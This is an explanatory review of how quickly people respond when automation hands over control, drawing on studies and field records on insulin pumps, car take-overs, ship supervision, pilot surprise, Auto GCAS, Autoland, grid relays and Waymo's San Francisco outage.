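Missing meal entries mostly lead to high glucose. In *Fully closed‐loop control with ultra‐rapid versus standard insulin lispro*, 17 adults ate a meal without an insulin bolus. Over eight hours, their glucose was in the target range 40 percent of the time with standard insulin and 49 percent with the ultra-rapid type, a difference that could be due to chance. Low glucose was rare with both.

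### Trials without meal announcements

If a controller handles missing entries well enough, it may not need meal entries. The CLOSE IT trial, reported in *Glycemic Outcomes During Outpatient Use of Automated Insulin Delivery Without Meal Announcement* (Wilkinson, Nanayakkara and colleagues, 2026), tested this in 73 adults with type 1 diabetes who used an open-source automated insulin delivery system. Participants entered their meals for 12 weeks and were then randomly assigned either to stop or to continue for another 12 weeks.

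The main outcome was time in range, the share of time with glucose between 3.9 and 10 millimoles per litre. It was 66 percent without entries and 69 percent with them. After adjustment for earlier results, the difference was 2.2 percentage points, or about half an hour a day, and the confidence interval extends to a loss of an hour and a half. *Closed Loop Open SourcE In Type 1 diabetes trial (CLOSE IT)*, a conference abstract, reports that the researchers had decided in advance to accept a loss of up to 7 points and that they found no significant difference in time with low glucose.

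| Trial | Participants | Comparison | Time in range | Low glucose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLOSE IT | 73 adults, type 1 | No entries or meal entries, 12 weeks | 66% and 69% | No significant difference |
| Pancreas4ALL | 16 adolescents, type 1 | No entries or carbohydrate counts, 3 days each | About 80 to 83% in all modes | Below 3.0: 0.0% and 1.05% of the time |
| Dialysis trial | 26 adults, type 2 | No entries or usual insulin treatment, 20 days each | 53% and 38% | Below 3.9: 0.1% and 0.2% of the time |
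| Second type 2 trial | 28 adults, type 2 | No entries or usual treatment, 8 weeks each | 66% and 32% | Similar |

Lal and colleagues describe Pancreas4ALL, a study at a residential camp. Low glucose was most common when participants entered exact carbohydrate counts, but the study was too short and small to be conclusive. Entering a count makes the pump deliver a large dose of insulin at once, so an overestimate can do more harm than entering nothing.

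The two trials in type 2 diabetes appear in *Automated Insulin Delivery for Patients with Type 2 Diabetes* and in a report by Physician's Weekly. Both show a large benefit from automation, but they compared it with usual treatment, so they do not show how much entering meals would have added.

Meal entries can still be useful with other controllers. *The changing landscape of automated insulin delivery* cites a randomised trial of a commercial system in adolescents. Those who chose one of three fixed meal sizes spent 73.5 percent of the time with their glucose in the target range, while those who counted carbohydrates spent 80.3 percent, or about an hour and a half more each day. The usefulness of a user's input depends partly on how well the system performs without it.

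Lal and colleagues describe open-source systems as the only ones that people outside trials could use without entering meals. The British company CamDiab has now announced approval for a commercial controller that also works without meal entries, and planned a pilot for early 2026, according to DISN UK's *World's first, commercially available, fully closed-loop algorithm*.

Unannounced exercise is harder for automated insulin delivery to handle than unannounced meals. Type1Better's *Can insulin delivery be fully automated?* summarises a trial in which a system without meal entries raised time in range by 6 percentage points compared with the participants' usual care. But in 82 supervised exercise sessions, low glucose interrupted the workout 16 times, and the participants needed sugar. The controller can add insulin when someone starts to eat, but it can't remove insulin already in the body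 when someone starts to run, so the user has to announce exercise beforehand for the announcement to help much.

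## Simulator experiments on how fast people answer

Drivers, pilots and ship operators often have far less time to answer than people managing diabetes. Researchers use simulators to measure how quickly and how well they respond, because many people can face the same simulated emergency with different amounts of time to act.

### Drivers taking over from an automated car

In a typical experiment, a simulated car drives itself while the participant reads, watches a video or talks on the phone. The car then reaches a situation it cannot handle and signals the driver to take over. Take-over time runs from that signal to the start of manual driving, but researchers disagree about when manual driving starts. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 articles, describes two definitions. Some researchers measure until the driver's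 hands are back on the wheel, while others measure until the first deliberate input, usually a turn of the steering wheel by more than 2 degrees or a press of the brake pedal by more than 10 percent.

Drivers take about the same time to put their hands back on the wheel in every scenario, perhaps because they do it by reflex. The time until they first deliberately steer or brake depends more on the traffic, so that first input is better evidence that they have begun to understand the scene. But a driver can steer or brake without knowing the reason for the take-over request. Suppose the car requests a take-over because of a sharp bend, and there is also thin fog. A driver who thinks the fog is the reason may brake but steer too late, and neither take-over time would show the mistake.

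*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 studies. The mean take-over time was 2.7 seconds, but the means for individual test conditions ranged from 0.7 to 19.8 seconds. Drivers responded faster when the situation was urgent, when the request included a sound or vibration, and when they had already done a take-over in the same experiment. They were slower when they held a device or had been looking away from the road. Age had no consistent effect.

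The following examples come from three experiments that Liang and colleagues summarise.

| Situation | Mean take-over time | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent, light traffic, no other task, younger drivers | 2.6 s | 1.0 s |
| Urgent, dense traffic, no other task, younger drivers | 3.5 s | 1.2 s |
| Urgent, dense traffic, phone conversation, younger drivers | 3.7 s | 1.2 s |
| Urgent, dense traffic, phone conversation, older drivers | 3.6 s | 1.1 s |
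| Urgent, light traffic, watching a video, visual and vibrating request | 1.9 s | 0.8 s |
| Not urgent, light traffic, reading, younger drivers | 3.6 s | 1.8 s |
| Not urgent, light traffic, reading, older drivers | 4.3 s | 1.8 s |

The first four rows come from the same experiment. Dense traffic added almost a second, while a phone conversation added very little. This suggests that most of the extra time went into working out what the other cars were doing.

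A designer who sets a deadline needs to know how long the slowest drivers take, and the mean is little help with that. Take-over times have a long tail because a few drivers need much longer than the rest. If the times in the last row follow a lognormal distribution, a common choice for such data, 29 percent of those drivers would need more than 5 seconds and 1.2 percent more than 10. Ten seconds is the shortest wait that UNECE's rules normally allow before an automated car begins to stop. In *Transition from automated to manual driving* (2020), Martens and Zhang, two of the researchers from the 129-study analysis, warn that they pooled averages, which hide the rare slow responses that end in collisions, and that they measured how fast drivers took over, not how well.

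Drivers also adjust to the time they have. Earlier reviews found that people with more time take over later but drive better afterwards, while people with very little time respond quickly but tend to overreact. A take-over time of 2 seconds in an urgent scenario therefore does not prove that 2 seconds is enough. Past a certain point, extra time stops helping, and a driver may dismiss a very early request as a false alarm. Liang and colleagues propose that the car should predict how long each driver will need in each situation and add a safety margin. They think the idea is promising but needs more testing.

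Real cars have produced shorter times than simulators. Liang and colleagues calculate a mean of 1.1 seconds from 1,143 take-overs that four manufacturers recorded. This is probably because manufacturers' test drivers watch the road throughout, which an ordinary owner will not do for long. *Human factors of transitions in automated driving* (Lu, Happee and colleagues, 2016) cites a pooled analysis of 18 experiments on automation in general, which found that the more of a task the machine did, the worse people performed when it failed.

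### Operators who supervise ships from shore

A ship's operator may have more time than a driver but also has more to work out. Veitch and colleagues (2024), in *Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels*, had 32 people supervise simulated vessels and intervene when something went wrong. The researchers varied five conditions:

- whether the participant was a trained navigator or a video gamer
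- whether the participant had watched passively for 5 or 30 minutes beforehand
- whether there were one or three vessels to supervise
- whether the participant had 20 or 60 seconds to act
- whether a decision support system was available

According to Christensen and colleagues, participants performed worse with three vessels than with one. The shorter time limit also affected how well they took over, and they did worse without decision support. The experiment had 32 participants and five conditions with two settings each, which make 32 combinations, so it was better suited to finding large effects than to showing how the conditions interact.

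Twenty seconds may be too short to take over even a single vessel. The first experiments on highly automated inland vessels (Shyshova and colleagues, 2024, cited by Christensen and colleagues) suggest take-over times of more than 20 seconds even in simplified scenarios. A vessel moving at 10 knots covers about 100 metres in that time. Merchant ship officers, who may first have to walk to the controls, estimated in a survey that they would need several minutes to respond and understand the situation. They also estimated that they would have several minutes available in a dangerous situation, but these estimates varied widely, so some take-overs would come too late.

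Supervising itself causes part of the delay. *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover* (2025) points out that people's minds drift when a task does not require them to do anything, and their picture of the situation gradually goes out of date.

Christensen and colleagues try to fill the gap by having the vessel act cautiously while the operator gets ready. An AI model looks at the camera image and either picks one short manoeuvre from a set that other software has already checked or holds the vessel's position. In tests on 40 harbour scenes, models that answered in under 10 seconds understood the scenes almost as well as slower ones. The manoeuvres also kept the vessel farther from fires than simple geometric rules did. This is the delaying action D from the waiting model, and it can finish before a typical operator has taken over.

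### Pilots who do not know what is coming

Airline pilots practise emergencies regularly in simulators, but they usually know which emergency to expect. Casner, Geven and Williams (2013), in *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events*, tested how much this matters. They gave 18 airline pilots three problems from standard training: a stall, a sudden change of wind near the ground, and an engine failure on take-off. The pilots faced each problem once in its familiar form and once without warning in less predictable circumstances.

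The pilots responded correctly and in much the same way when the problem came in its familiar form. When it came unannounced, their responses were less appropriate and varied widely. Landman and colleagues (2017) found a similar effect in *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots*, in which 20 airline pilots had more trouble following the stall recovery procedure when the stall surprised them.

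Both experiments suggest that the pilots knew what to do but were slow to recognise when to do it. Boeing didn't account for this recognition time when it assumed that 737 MAX crews would react almost immediately, and a designer who takes a response time from training sessions makes the same mistake.

Surprise is also difficult to study, because each participant can be surprised only once or twice. Even before the first event, participants know that the researchers have probably planned something. In the pooled driving data, participants responded faster once they had experienced a take-over. A real driver may go months without one, and an airline pilot may never meet a particular failure. People therefore probably respond more slowly in everyday use than in simulators.

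Participants in a simulator are in no danger, and it is unclear how this affects their response times. They may pay less attention than real drivers, which would make the measured times too long. But the times could also be too short, because fear can make people freeze or fix on the wrong problem, and an experiment cannot ethically create the fear of imminent death. Simulators are more reliable for comparing two designs under the same conditions than for predicting how many seconds a frightened person will need.

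### Many alarms at once

Most of these experiments present one problem at a time, but in a chemical plant a single failure can set off dozens of alarms, because each affected pump, tank and valve has its own. ISA-18.2, an industry standard for alarm systems, treats more than 10 alarms in 10 minutes for one operator as an alarm flood. At that rate, the operator has less than a minute on average to read each alarm, find the cause and respond.

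Real alarm floods can be far worse. Before the explosion at Texaco's refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, in 1994, two operators received 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes, or one every 2.4 seconds. Split equally, that would have given each operator less than 5 seconds per alarm. Five seconds is barely enough for a driver to take over a car after a clear request, so a plant cannot count on operators to answer any one alarm during such a flood. An accident cannot show how performance falls as the alarm rate rises, which would take an experiment that varies the rate.

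Supervising several machines raises the same problem. *Overloaded, underloaded or in control* reports estimates that one person can supervise anywhere from 2 to 12 automated vehicles or robots. They differ largely because most experiments combine watching the vehicles with intervening, and interventions vary in length and difficulty.

### Warnings compared with automatic action

If people answer too slowly, the machine can act for them. Inagaki and Sheridan's probability model predicts that this prevents more accidents than a warning if the machine has judged the danger correctly. *Adaptive Automation via Driver Behavior Monitoring* (Inagaki and Itoh, 2006) tested the two approaches with ten students in a moving driving simulator. The students drove at about 80 km/h while a voice asked them to add two numbers every three seconds, which made them less aware of the traffic.

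In one scenario, the driver's lane was closed ahead and a faster car was approaching in the blind spot of the next lane. If the driver started to move over, the driver's car either gave a spoken warning or cancelled the steering input (hard protection). In the other scenario, a car cut in front and braked sharply, and the driver's car either gave a warning or braked by itself. Each student faced each scenario twice with each type of support.

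| Situation | Collisions without support | With a warning | With automatic action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lane change towards a hidden car | 13 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| Car cuts in and brakes | 7 of 20 | 2 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

Automatic braking prevented every collision, and blocking the steering did slightly worse than a warning, but both differences from the warning are small enough to be due to chance. The large improvement over driving without support is also somewhat uncertain, because all the students drove without support first and so had more practice by the time they received it.

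The students' opinions differed more clearly. They rated the warning and the blocked steering as about equally effective, but found the blocked steering significantly less acceptable. For braking, they accepted both types of support equally. Inagaki and Sheridan suggest that people accept a machine that does what they have failed to do, but are reluctant to accept one that stops them doing what they want. Inagaki, Itoh and Nagai (2007) report in *Support by Warning or by Action* that participants accepted actions the machine started by itself as long as these could not surprise them.

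Inagaki and Sheridan also report that when drivers disregarded warnings, the warnings were less effective than automatic action in both kinds of situation. The counts above agree with this for braking but not for lane changes. In the experiments, the computer was assumed never to misread the traffic or the driver, which favours automatic action because it excludes false interventions.

The same group then tried soft protection, which made the steering wheel slightly heavier. Itoh's *Human Monitoring-Based Driving Support* reports results for four lane-change situations with ten drives each. Drivers collided 18 times in 40 drives without support, 4 times with a warning and twice with soft protection. All four collisions after a warning happened in the situation where every driver without support had collided. With soft protection, there were no collisions in that situation.

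Soft protection failed when one vehicle was hidden and another was visible in the mirror. According to Itoh, a driver felt the wheel's resistance, thought it was about the visible vehicle, and continued into the hidden one. *Driver Support Functions under Resource-Limited Situations* (Inagaki, Itoh and Nagai, 2008) likewise concludes that a driver's faulty reasoning can make soft protection less effective. The stiff wheel was itself an ambiguous input, because it signalled a problem without identifying it. A display showing the hidden vehicle's position could have removed the doubt.

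Muslim and Itoh's *Design and Evaluation of Adaptive Collision Avoidance Systems* compared soft protection, which resists the driver's steering, with hard protection, which blocks it, in a larger series of experiments with 130 drivers and varied hazards. The first experiment gave 48 drivers a system that could detect only vehicles in the blind spot. Some hazards were outside its range, such as a car approaching fast from farther behind. Drivers collided in 39 of 96 cases with soft protection and in 43 of 96 with hard protection. No group drove without protection, so it is unclear whether either kind helped.

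The researchers then widened the detection area and tested four groups of ten drivers. Collisions occurred in 27 of 40 cases without support, 10 of 40 with soft protection, and none with hard protection. A third system, which blocked the steering only when the other vehicle was in the blind spot and otherwise resisted it, had 5 collisions, but drivers trusted it more than full blocking. Hard protection was therefore clearly better when the sensors covered the hazards but had no advantage otherwise.

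Dislike of hard protection is not universal. In another blind-spot experiment, drivers accepted it as readily as soft protection, and it prevented more collisions.

### Whether people check or simply agree

A person who answers in time may still repeat the machine's output. Itoh describes a test of collision warnings in which 20 drivers followed a car that braked at different strengths. During the hardest braking, drivers had 10 collisions in 200 trials without an alarm, none with an early alarm, and 3 with an alarm timed to match when each driver normally braked.

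The early alarm looks best, but some drivers began to brake when they heard it instead of when the situation looked dangerous. In an earlier experiment by the same group, drivers with this habit braked much later when the alarm failed to sound. The later alarm barely changed drivers' normal habits, so they were still checking the road themselves. Which alarm is safer overall depends on how often it fails.

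Professionals also follow wrong advice. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998) gave airline pilots in a simulator a false message that an engine was on fire. The other instruments showed a normal engine, but every pilot who received the message shut the engine down. Many later remembered seeing other signs of fire that were not there. Requiring a two-step command to shut down the engine would probably not have stopped them.

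*Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reports a similar pattern among students doing a simulated flight task. Some had a computer aid that was usually right. When its advice contradicted instruments that they knew to be fully reliable, these students followed the advice about 65 percent of the time. When the aid failed to mention a problem, they missed it in 41 percent of cases, compared with 3 percent for students without an aid.

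Training may help people use such systems well. In the last of Muslim and Itoh's experiments, 42 drivers practised with the adaptive steering system over a month. They collided in 26 of 168 cases in their first session with the system, 8 in the next and none in the last. But they met the same four types of hazard every time and the experiment had no untrained comparison group, so they may have learned the hazards more than the system.

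The smartwatch wearers studied by Hup and colleagues cancelled nearly all vibrating alarms in time, but they only had to notice the alarm and respond. To stop a wrong engine shutdown during a veto window, a person must also recognise that the shutdown is wrong. If people recognise 35 percent of wrong recommendations, as the students did, and cancel those as reliably as the smartwatch wearers cancelled alarms, a 10-second window stops about 34 percent of wrong actions. A 20-second window stops only about 35 percent unless people use the extra time to check.

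## Field records of systems that act without asking

Unlike simulator experiments, field records include emergencies that nobody planned. Some fighter aircraft pull themselves away from the ground, some light aircraft can land themselves, and relays disconnect power lines, all without asking anyone first. The records cover about a dozen rescues by the fighters, one emergency landing by the light aircraft, and almost 20,000 relay operations a year in North America.

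### Fighter aircraft that avoid the ground

Fighter pilots sometimes fly undamaged aircraft into the ground because they pass out under high acceleration, lose track of which way is up, or concentrate too long on a target. Lockheed Martin's *Saving the Good Guys with Auto GCAS Technology*, citing US Air Force figures, attributes 26 percent of aircraft losses and 75 percent of F-16 pilot deaths to such crashes. Lockheed Martin, the Air Force Research Laboratory and NASA developed the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) to prevent them, and it entered service on the F-16 in late 2014.

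The system repeats three steps throughout the flight:

1. It uses the aircraft's position, motion and known performance to predict the path the aircraft would follow if a recovery started now.
2. It compares that path with a stored digital map of the terrain, plus a safety margin.
3. It does nothing as long as the path clears the terrain. When the path is about to stop clearing it, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g, five times the normal force of gravity.

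An F-16 diving at 30 degrees and 250 metres per second loses 125 metres of height every second. In a 5 g pull-up, gravity offsets about 1 g, and the remaining 4 g bend the flight path into a curve with a radius of about 1,600 metres, so the aircraft loses about 210 metres before it is level. If it is upside down and needs 2 seconds to roll upright first, it loses another 250 metres. In a 60-degree dive at the same speed, the pull-up alone takes about 800 metres. A system that always pulled up at the same height would therefore act too late in some dives and interrupt ordinary low flying at other times.

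A steep dive is ambiguous because the pilot may be unconscious or attacking a target. The system can tell these apart without examining the pilot. A capable pilot will nearly always pull up before the last moment at which recovery is possible, so a dive that continues to that point is evidence that something is wrong.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the pilot is incapacitated in 1 of every 10,000 steep dives. Five seconds before the last moment, 20 percent of capable pilots are still diving, so the chance that a pilot who is still diving is incapacitated is only 0.05 percent. At the last moment, only 1 in 100,000 capable pilots is still diving, and that chance is 91 percent. A warning would have to sound earlier, because the pilot needs time to respond. If responding took 2 seconds, the warning would have to sound 250 metres higher in the 30-degree dive, when many more capable pilots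 are still diving on purpose.

The designers put doing no harm first, not impeding the pilot second, and avoiding collisions third. So, unlike the designers of the defibrillator vest, they wanted the system to stay passive when its data are too poor to trust, even though it may then fail to prevent a crash. An unneeded 5 g pull-up can ruin an attack or bring the aircraft close to another one in formation, and pilots who experienced it often would probably switch the system off.

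If designers add 50 metres to the safety margin above the terrain because the map may be wrong, the system will act 0.4 seconds earlier in the 30-degree dive and take over from a few more pilots who could have recovered on their own.

Pilots can override Auto GCAS, for example if they can see that the map is wrong. The override does no harm if the pilot is unconscious and cannot use it. It is riskier with a disoriented pilot, who may be convinced that the aircraft is already climbing and resist a correct recovery.

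In May 2016, a foreign student pilot passed out in a hard turn while training with the Arizona Air National Guard. Auto GCAS rolled the F-16 upright and began to pull up. The pilot regained consciousness during the recovery and pulled harder. According to Air Force Reserve Command, the student later visited the squadron that had tested the system. One of the squadron's pilots, Major Aaron George, and a photographer had died in 2001 in the kind of crash the student avoided, in an aircraft without Auto GCAS.

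The number of rescues has grown slowly. Air & Space Forces Magazine counted four pilots saved in 2016. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Congressional report commends AFRL for life-saving collision avoidance technology* reports 10 aircraft and 11 pilots saved, and its *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* reports 11 aircraft and 12 pilots. Lockheed Martin has the highest count, 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. The counts probably differ because they date from different years. Air Education and Training Command's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026) describes the Air Force as still expanding and upgrading the system, so the total may have risen since.

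Neither Lockheed Martin nor the laboratory reports, alongside these rescues, how many pull-ups were unneeded or how many crashes happened with the system switched on. Air & Space Forces Magazine does mention that the test squadron was still testing fixes for issues found in the field.

### Light aircraft that land themselves

Auto GCAS returns control within seconds, while Autoland, which the avionics maker Garmin introduced in 2019, flies the rest of the journey. King Air Magazine's *Garmin Autoland Achieves First Confirmed In-service Activation* reports that more than 1,700 aircraft have Autoland.

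A pilot or passenger can start Autoland by pressing a button. It also starts by itself if the pilot does not interact with the aircraft for a certain time or if the cabin loses pressure, according to AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation* (2025). It then chooses an airport, flies there and broadcasts its plans by radio. It lowers the flaps and landing gear before landing, then brakes to a stop and shuts down the engines. A pilot can cancel it at any time, normally with the autopilot's disconnect switch.

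Both automatic triggers are indirect evidence that the pilot is incapacitated. Silence is weak evidence during a long cruise, when a healthy pilot may have nothing to do. Loss of pressure means the pilot may soon be incapacitated, because at 23,000 feet a person without extra oxygen can act sensibly for only minutes.

Asking the pilot would help less here than it does with the defibrillator vest. Lack of oxygen clouds judgement before it causes unconsciousness, and people affected by it often feel well, so a pilot could confirm that everything was fine and pass out soon afterwards. In 2005 a Helios Airways Boeing 737 climbed out of Cyprus without pressurising. The pilots misunderstood the warnings and lost consciousness. The autopilot kept the aircraft flying until it ran out of fuel and crashed near Athens, killing all 121 people on board.

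Autoland's first complete use in a real emergency came on 20 December 2025. A Beechcraft King Air B200 had left Aspen, Colorado, with two pilots and no passengers. As it climbed through 23,000 feet, the cabin rapidly lost pressure. The pilots put on their oxygen masks. Autoland and a related emergency descent mode engaged automatically, and the aircraft landed safely at Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver.

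The head of Buffalo River Aviation, the aircraft's operator, said in a statement published by AIN that the pilots were conscious throughout and chose not to cancel Autoland. They were in cloud and icing conditions over mountains and did not know why the pressure had failed. The operator's head also mentioned the "binary (all-or-nothing) function" of the emergency systems. The pilots monitored the landing and were ready to take over if Autoland malfunctioned.

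The operator gave this account of its own crew. ABC News' *Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland system in 1st use* (2025) reports that the FAA told reporters the pilot had lost communication with air traffic control. AVBrief's *Autoland Saves King Air, Everyone Safe, FAA, NTSB Launch Probes (Updated)* reports that the FAA said it was investigating.

If the operator's account is right, Autoland acted on a false reading of the crew's condition but still did something they found useful. A statistician could fairly count the flight as a success or as a false detection. The pilots understandably left Autoland on, which gave them time, as a good fallback state does. Cancelling would have meant flying by hand in ice and cloud, wearing masks, while they tried to find out what had failed.

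The false reading had consequences on the ground. Autoland repeatedly broadcast "pilot incapacitation" and the number of minutes until landing. The tower controller treated the King Air as an aircraft without a working radio, cleared it to land on any runway, and told another pilot that the airport was closed and might stay closed for some time. A pilot flying nearby told AIN that he had heard someone on the emergency frequency, apparently speaking through an oxygen mask, report a loss of cabin pressure. That was the correct explanation, but the automatic message contradicted it.

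The controller could not tell why nobody had cancelled Autoland. An unconscious crew would not have cancelled it, but this crew was conscious and left it on because they wanted its help. Garmin could add a button that means "the pilot is conscious, continue the landing", which would distinguish the two cases and correct the broadcast. A pilot short of oxygen might also press it, so the button should change only the broadcast.

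### Relays that disconnect power lines

Relays have by far the largest record. Engineers call a relay dependable if it rarely misses a needed trip, and secure if it rarely trips when it should not. 1oo2 voting favours dependability, and 2oo2 voting favours security.

North American utilities report every "misoperation", which includes unneeded trips, failures to trip and trips that come too late. The *2025 RF Misoperation Assessment* (2025), from ReliabilityFirst, a regional reliability organisation, defines the misoperation rate as the percentage of all operations that are misoperations. The counts below come from NERC's *State of Reliability* (2025).

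| Year | Operations | Misoperations | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 18,296 | 1,170 | 6.4% |
| 2021 | 17,454 | 1,172 | 6.7% |
| 2022 | 17,809 | 1,154 | 6.5% |
| 2023 | 17,871 | 1,118 | 6.3% |
| 2024 | 19,370 | 1,085 | 5.6% |

Human error caused at least 43 percent of the misoperations in 2024. Incorrect settings accounted for 26 percent, mistakes left after work on the equipment for 9 percent, and design errors and logic errors for 4 percent each. Relay failures were the other leading cause. Many relays therefore worked as configured, but people had configured them incorrectly, and a second relay with the same wrong setting would have responded the same way.

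In Texas, the misoperation rate rose from 4.6 to 6.0 percent in 2025, and 17 percent of misoperations had no known cause, according to Texas RE's *2025 Assessment of Reliability Performance for the Texas Interconnection* (2026). Unexplained misoperations are a particular concern because engineers cannot correct them, so they may recur. In ReliabilityFirst's region, the rate has stayed roughly constant since 2022.

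Relays on the western grid misoperated in 53 of 1,223 operations in the last quarter of 2025, a rate of 4.3 percent. WECC's *Reliability and Security Indicator Dashboard* (2026) reports that six of the 53 were failures to trip, or slow trips, during a fault, which is about 0.5 percent of all operations. Unneeded trips are much more common than these failures across the continent too, so in practice the relays are more dependable than secure.

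This balance is reasonable for a single line. WECC, which oversees reliability in the west, considers failures to trip and slow trips more serious than unneeded trips, because the fault stays on the grid longer and relays farther away have to clear it. But the 2003 blackout showed how unneeded trips can spread when the whole grid is under strain. Misoperations played a part in 34 of the 60 transmission disturbances that NERC analysed for 2024.

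The overall rate also does not measure how serious each error is. WECC's *2024 Misoperations Report* (2025) gives the lowest western rate in five years, 4.55 percent, although misoperations from incorrect settings rose 60 percent to 88. NERC has introduced an impact score that accounts for voltage, equipment type, cause and kind of error. The highest western score since 2020 was for a transformer breaker that tripped too slowly during a fault because of an incorrect setting.

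The misoperation rate can rise because the grid is performing better. In NERC's north-eastern region, misoperations rose from 145 in 2023 to 191 in 2024 while total operations fell from 1,752 to 1,559, which raised the rate from 8.3 to 12.3 percent. Had operations stayed at their 2023 level, the rate would have reached only 10.9 percent, so about a third of the increase came from the drop in operations. NERC attributes that drop to milder conditions, better tree trimming or investment in equipment. Around half of the region's misoperations happen when there is no fault, and these do not become rarer when faults do. A change in how one company reported its errors also contributed to the increase.

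Better measurements can improve both dependability and security. ReliabilityFirst's *2026 RF Protection Workshop Presentations* (2026) describe a transformer that was severely damaged by a fault inside its tap changer, the mechanism that adjusts its voltage. The relay compared the currents in the transformer's windings, but it was insensitive to a small internal fault because it had to tolerate normal measurement errors and the effects of load.

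Engineers from the relay's maker, Schweitzer Engineering Laboratories (SEL), replayed the recorded currents to a relay that also measured the imbalance between the three phases. Balanced load does not affect that measurement, so the relay can respond to much smaller faults. The engineers delayed the new function by two cycles, or 33 milliseconds, to keep it from tripping wrongly during large faults elsewhere. It still tripped four cycles before the original function. This is one recording, chosen by a company that sells the relay, but it shows that a delay added to prevent false trips need not make protection slower overall.

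### What a count of rescues can prove

Counting an activation of Auto GCAS as a rescue means judging that the aircraft would otherwise have crashed. That judgement is safe if the pilot was unconscious in a steep dive, but much less so if the pilot was distracted and about to look up. Because Auto GCAS acts only when almost no time is left, few of its activations can have replaced a recovery that the pilot would have made anyway. Even so, the Air Force and the manufacturer count the rescues, and both have reasons to want a high number.

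The larger gap is that the records don't show how many emergencies the system faced. Twelve rescued aircraft would mean a success rate of 100 percent if there were no crashes, but 67 percent if there were six. The Air Force Research Laboratory says that Auto GCAS can prevent 98 percent of F-16 crashes of this type, but the rescues cannot confirm that figure. Even if the system worked in 12 emergencies out of 12, its true success rate could still be only 78 percent, because a system with that rate would succeed 12 times in a row 5 percent of the time. By the same standard, showing a rate of at least 98 percent would take 149 successes without a failure. Autoland's single landing is compatible with almost any success rate, although its test flights provide further evidence.

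Crash rates would be more informative than counts of rescues. The Air Force fitted Auto GCAS to newer F-16s from 2014, but Lockheed Martin didn't expect the older Block 30 aircraft to receive it until 2020. Researchers could compare how often the two groups hit the ground per flight hour between those dates. The comparison would be imperfect because the groups may have flown different missions, but it would include crashes the system failed to prevent and any it caused. It would also reveal whether pilots took more risks because they trusted the system.

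The relay statistics include enough failures to detect trends. They reveal poor security better than poor dependability, because an unneeded trip is obvious at once, while a relay that cannot trip can look normal for years until a fault occurs.

Even a large record covers only the conditions in which the system has worked so far. On 15 August 2023 a logic error in a protection scheme disconnected a 500-kilovolt line in north-eastern Brazil. About 85 percent of the generation there, mostly wind and solar, connects to the grid through inverters. Wind and solar farms supported the voltage far less than their owners' computer models had predicted. Just over half a second after the line was disconnected, another automatic scheme disconnected four more. The disturbance spread, and automatic equipment cut off 31 percent of the country's electricity demand to stop the grid's frequency from falling.

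Ricardo Abboud, an SEL engineer, explains in the ReliabilityFirst presentations why established relay designs made this worse. After a disturbance, generators in different regions can speed up and slow down against each other, which engineers call a power swing. The swing lowers the impedance that a relay measures, much as a fault does. Traditional relays tell the two apart by timing the impedance as it crosses two boundaries. It crosses almost instantly during a fault and more slowly during a swing, so the relay does not trip if the crossing is slow.

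That test relied on the inertia of the heavy rotating generators in conventional power stations, which keeps swings slow. Inverters contribute little inertia. In Brazil the impedance crossed both boundaries in less than half a cycle, or about 8 milliseconds, and some relays misclassified the swing as a fault. Years of correct operation had not revealed the problem because earlier swings had been slower. SEL now sells a relay that continuously measures how quickly the impedance changes and does not need the boundaries.

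Data centres are creating another new situation because their own protection switches them to backup power when the grid's voltage dips. When a lightning arrester failed on a line in Virginia in July 2024, about 1,500 megawatts of data-centre demand disappeared from the grid at almost the same moment, as Texas RE describes. The American Public Power Association (2026) reports two more such losses, each over 1,000 megawatts, in 2025. Losing that much demand suddenly can raise the grid's voltage and frequency. The danger would be visible only in the combined records, because each data centre's own record would show a correct response to a voltage dip.

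## Vehicles that depend on a person at a distance

Driverless cars can also cause trouble when hundreds respond to the same event in the same sensible way. Waymo, the self-driving company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had about 3,000 cars in February 2026, according to its *Advice, not control* (2026). The cars drive themselves, but the software can send a question to remote assistance when it is unsure. Many answers came too late in San Francisco in December 2025, and one was wrong in Austin, Texas, three weeks later.

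### The San Francisco power outage

On 20 December 2025 a fire at a substation cut the power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and take turns. Sometimes a car first requests confirmation from a remote agent and waits for an answer before proceeding. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

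Waymo (2026) later gave California's Public Utilities Commission a timeline. The first signals failed around noon, and for several hours the cars had no notable difficulty. At about 5 pm, requests rose well above normal, answers slowed, and some cars stood waiting at intersections. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm.

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area. They stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times, and in over 96 percent of those stops the car eventually drove on by itself. Some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion, so the total overstates the effect of slow answers.

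The county's transportation authority reports that people had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times (SFCTA, 2026). At least three cars obstructed emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. City staff called Waymo's emergency hotline 31 times and once spent 53 minutes on hold, according to The Voice of San Francisco.

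Like the first Electric Elves agents, the cars had requested an answer without setting a deadline. But here the delay mostly burdened people outside the cars, and standing still at an intersection was a poor fallback.

Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that the cars' software did not seem to have failed. He called the event an "operational management failure" because Waymo could not help so many cars at once. He said the company should have suspended service as soon as the problems began. Waymo told a city hearing that it wanted riders to reach their destinations safely, so it had not cancelled trips immediately.

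Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, disagreed that the outage was too rare to plan for. "California loses power all the time," she said in Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025).

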